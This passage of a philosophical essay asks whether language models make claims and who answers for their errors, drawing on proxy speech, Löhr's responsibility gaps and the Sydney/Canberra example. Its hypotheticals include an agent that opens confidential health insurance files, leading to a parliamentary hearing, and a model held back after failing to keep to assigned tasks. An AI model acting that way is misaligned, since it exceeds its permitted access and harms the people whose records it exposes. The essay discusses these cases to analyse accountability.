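The objection that the corrections fall on a successor, because the June version replaces the one that made the mistake, is weaker than it seems. During training, one model both gives answers and changes. It may output "Sydney" on Monday, get a low score, and output "Canberra" on Tuesday. Anna's brain also changes between dinners, and we still consider her the same person. If the developer made the June version by training the March weights further, we could reasonably say that the same model had improved. If the developer started again from raw text, the June version benefits from the March error as a younger sister benefits from rules her parents made after her brother's accident.

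Even when the developer trains the model further, it is hard to say which model is being held responsible. At release, the developer has many copies of one set of weights. The copies that answer users stay the same, while another copy goes back into training. All of them descend from the model that learned to say "Sydney", but the training corrects only the copy that didn't mislead anybody.

### Does the developer speak through the model?

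An official who announces that the city council approves a new bus station is speaking for the council, not giving her own approval, and may have voted against it. She is a proxy, and the council is her principal. Green and Michel (2022) argue in *What Might Machines Mean?* that a machine could be a proxy too. In one of their examples, a clerk writes to a taxpayer who paid the state of Missouri $1,234 but owed $1,432. The state is already committed to demanding the missing $198, and the clerk makes the demand on its behalf.

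Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Some machines produce sentences on behalf of a principal and within the limits of what that principal is committed to.
2. A machine that does this performs speech acts, such as assertions and warnings, provided that it has the objective of communicating. It need not also aim to have its audience recognise that objective.
3. So some machines perform speech acts.

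Green and Michel doubt that a system that only posts speeding fines would qualify, because it has no objectives of its own. They think a police robot that questioned drivers and had some discretion over the fine would qualify. They claim that such machines are technologically possible, not that anyone has built one.

Given the limit on what a proxy can say, the model could not have made the Sydney error on the developer's behalf. Missouri has a position on what the taxpayer owes, but the developer does not hold that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If it has any view, it is that the capital is Canberra. If offering a model as a source of information committed the developer in advance to whatever the model outputs, the developer would be committed to both "Sydney" and "Canberra" whenever two users got those different answers. Developers also commonly warn users that answers may be wrong,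 which a principal would not normally say about its spokesman.

The proxy view works better when the principal has authority over the subject, as an airline has over its refunds. Sometimes the principal is the user. Leighton notes that when a user asks a model to draft an email, the communicative intentions are the user's. If she sends a client the sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia", she has made the claim, and the client should take it up with her.

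Green and Michel credit Philip Nickel with the point that the people and companies behind such systems are ultimately responsible for what the systems say. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that a speaker owes the truth of her claim to the particular person she is talking to. He imagines a home assistant that keeps learning after it is sold. If its owner orders chocolate and gets socks, the retailer owes her an apology. But if the assistant wrongly tells her that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks she can't reasonably hold the company responsible, because it sold her a device that would make mistakes while it learned, and one mistake doesn't make the device defective. So nobody at the company answers for this claim. Löhr concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they don't really say anything,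 which would leave us with no words for what they do.

Löhr is right that selling a reliable product differs from vouching for each of its outputs. The maker of a thermometer owes its customers a working thermometer, but not a defence of every reading. The same example also weakens his dilemma, because we can say that a reading is wrong, that we relied on it and that the thermometer needs replacing without supposing that anyone made a claim. A chatbot may differ from a thermometer because it can output reasons, but the lack of a responsible human doesn't establish that it differs.

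He also quotes Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, who argue that a chatbot can't be sanctioned by a loss of credibility because it has no interests, so nothing can be bad for it. As with the loss of an entitlement, having no interests is an obstacle only if sanctions have to be bad for their target.

The law can hold a developer responsible, and so give an injured user someone to sue, without deciding who spoke. *The Phantom Agent* argues that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to identifiable people or companies because the law uses intent to allocate blame and manage risk, and has never used it only to describe mental states.

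### A hearing and a postponed release

Suppose an agent, a model that carries out tasks by using other software, opens confidential files in a country's public health insurance scheme, and a parliamentary committee asks the developer to explain. The case raises the question of whom to hold responsible, although opening a file isn't making a claim.

The developer is expected to explain what happened. It can justify what happened, excuse it or admit fault, and if its answers are poor, people will have less reason to accept its next assurance. The committee could in principle question the agent as well, and the replies might be informative, but a bad one would count against the developer. It is also unclear what the committee would be questioning, since a new run of the same weights would process the record of the earlier run as text. The developer avoids this problem because it can authorise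 a person who took no part in the events to speak for it, which is ordinary proxy assertion.

Suppose a developer postpones a release because the model did not reliably keep to its assigned tasks in internal tests. This might look like an internal sanction on the model, since the developer applied a standard, found that the model fell short and withheld it from public use.

Whether delaying a model's release after it fails the developer's tests sanctions the model depends on whether the model is more like a learner driver or a car. A learner who fails her driving test doesn't get a licence, but she can dispute the result or practise and try again. A car that fails a crash test loses nothing, and the manufacturer bears the cost. The model seems closer to the car. The delay costs the developer revenue and keeps the model from customers who want it. If the developer trains the model until it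 passes, the weights it releases will differ from the ones it held back. The delay isn't a case of others holding the developer responsible either, because the developer ran the tests and made the decision itself. It acted responsibly without being sanctioned by anyone.

In both cases, people and companies face the questions and bear the costs. This is only weak support for Fenoglio's view that making models behave well is a matter of constraints within human institutions, because it reflects only how institutions currently work. A parliament that had never considered questioning an agent would act the same way whether or not Fenoglio was right.

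### Memory and learning after release

A memory feature could connect the March chat with the June one. Suppose a service saves a note in March that the user corrected "Sydney" to "Canberra", and in June the new version processes the note and outputs, "I got this wrong in March." On the definition that Congdon quotes from Chalmers, an instance succeeds an earlier one if it receives the conversation history as its context. A one-line note isn't the history, so by that definition the June chat begins a new thread. But Anna doesn't remember whole conversations either, so it would be reasonable to loosen the definition.

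Each user would then have a long-lived interlocutor with its own record, and she could trust it less if it kept making mistakes. But her distrust wouldn't spread the way Anna's reputation does. Carla can warn Ben about the same Anna he will meet, whereas a user's friend would meet an interlocutor with different notes, so her warning would be useful to him only as information about the version or the developer.

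Continual learning would be a bigger change, because the weights would keep changing after release. Löhr writes that companion apps such as Replika already adapt to users by adjusting their networks, but an app can store what a user told it without changing its weights. If the weights did change, a user's correction would alter the system that answered "Sydney" on Monday, and it would answer "Canberra" in a new chat on Tuesday. The deployed model would no longer be separate from the model in training, and the objection about successors would mostly disappear. This would work best if each user had her own copy. If everyone shared one set of weights, one user's correction would alter answers in other people's conversations, and a user who wrongly believed that the capital was Sydney could reverse it.

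Feedback isn't a sanction just because it reaches the system that caused the harm. Löhr takes an example from Andreas Matthias's 2004 work on responsibility for learning machines. A lift learns from the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses a meeting. The lift that caused the delay will still be there next year and will adjust its behaviour, but adjusting it doesn't hold it responsible for the missed meeting. Löhr's home assistant, unlike the lift, can give reasons. When its owner comes home to cold food because it didn't turn on the oven at six, she can ask it why, check the reason it gives, and tell it that the reason is a bad one.
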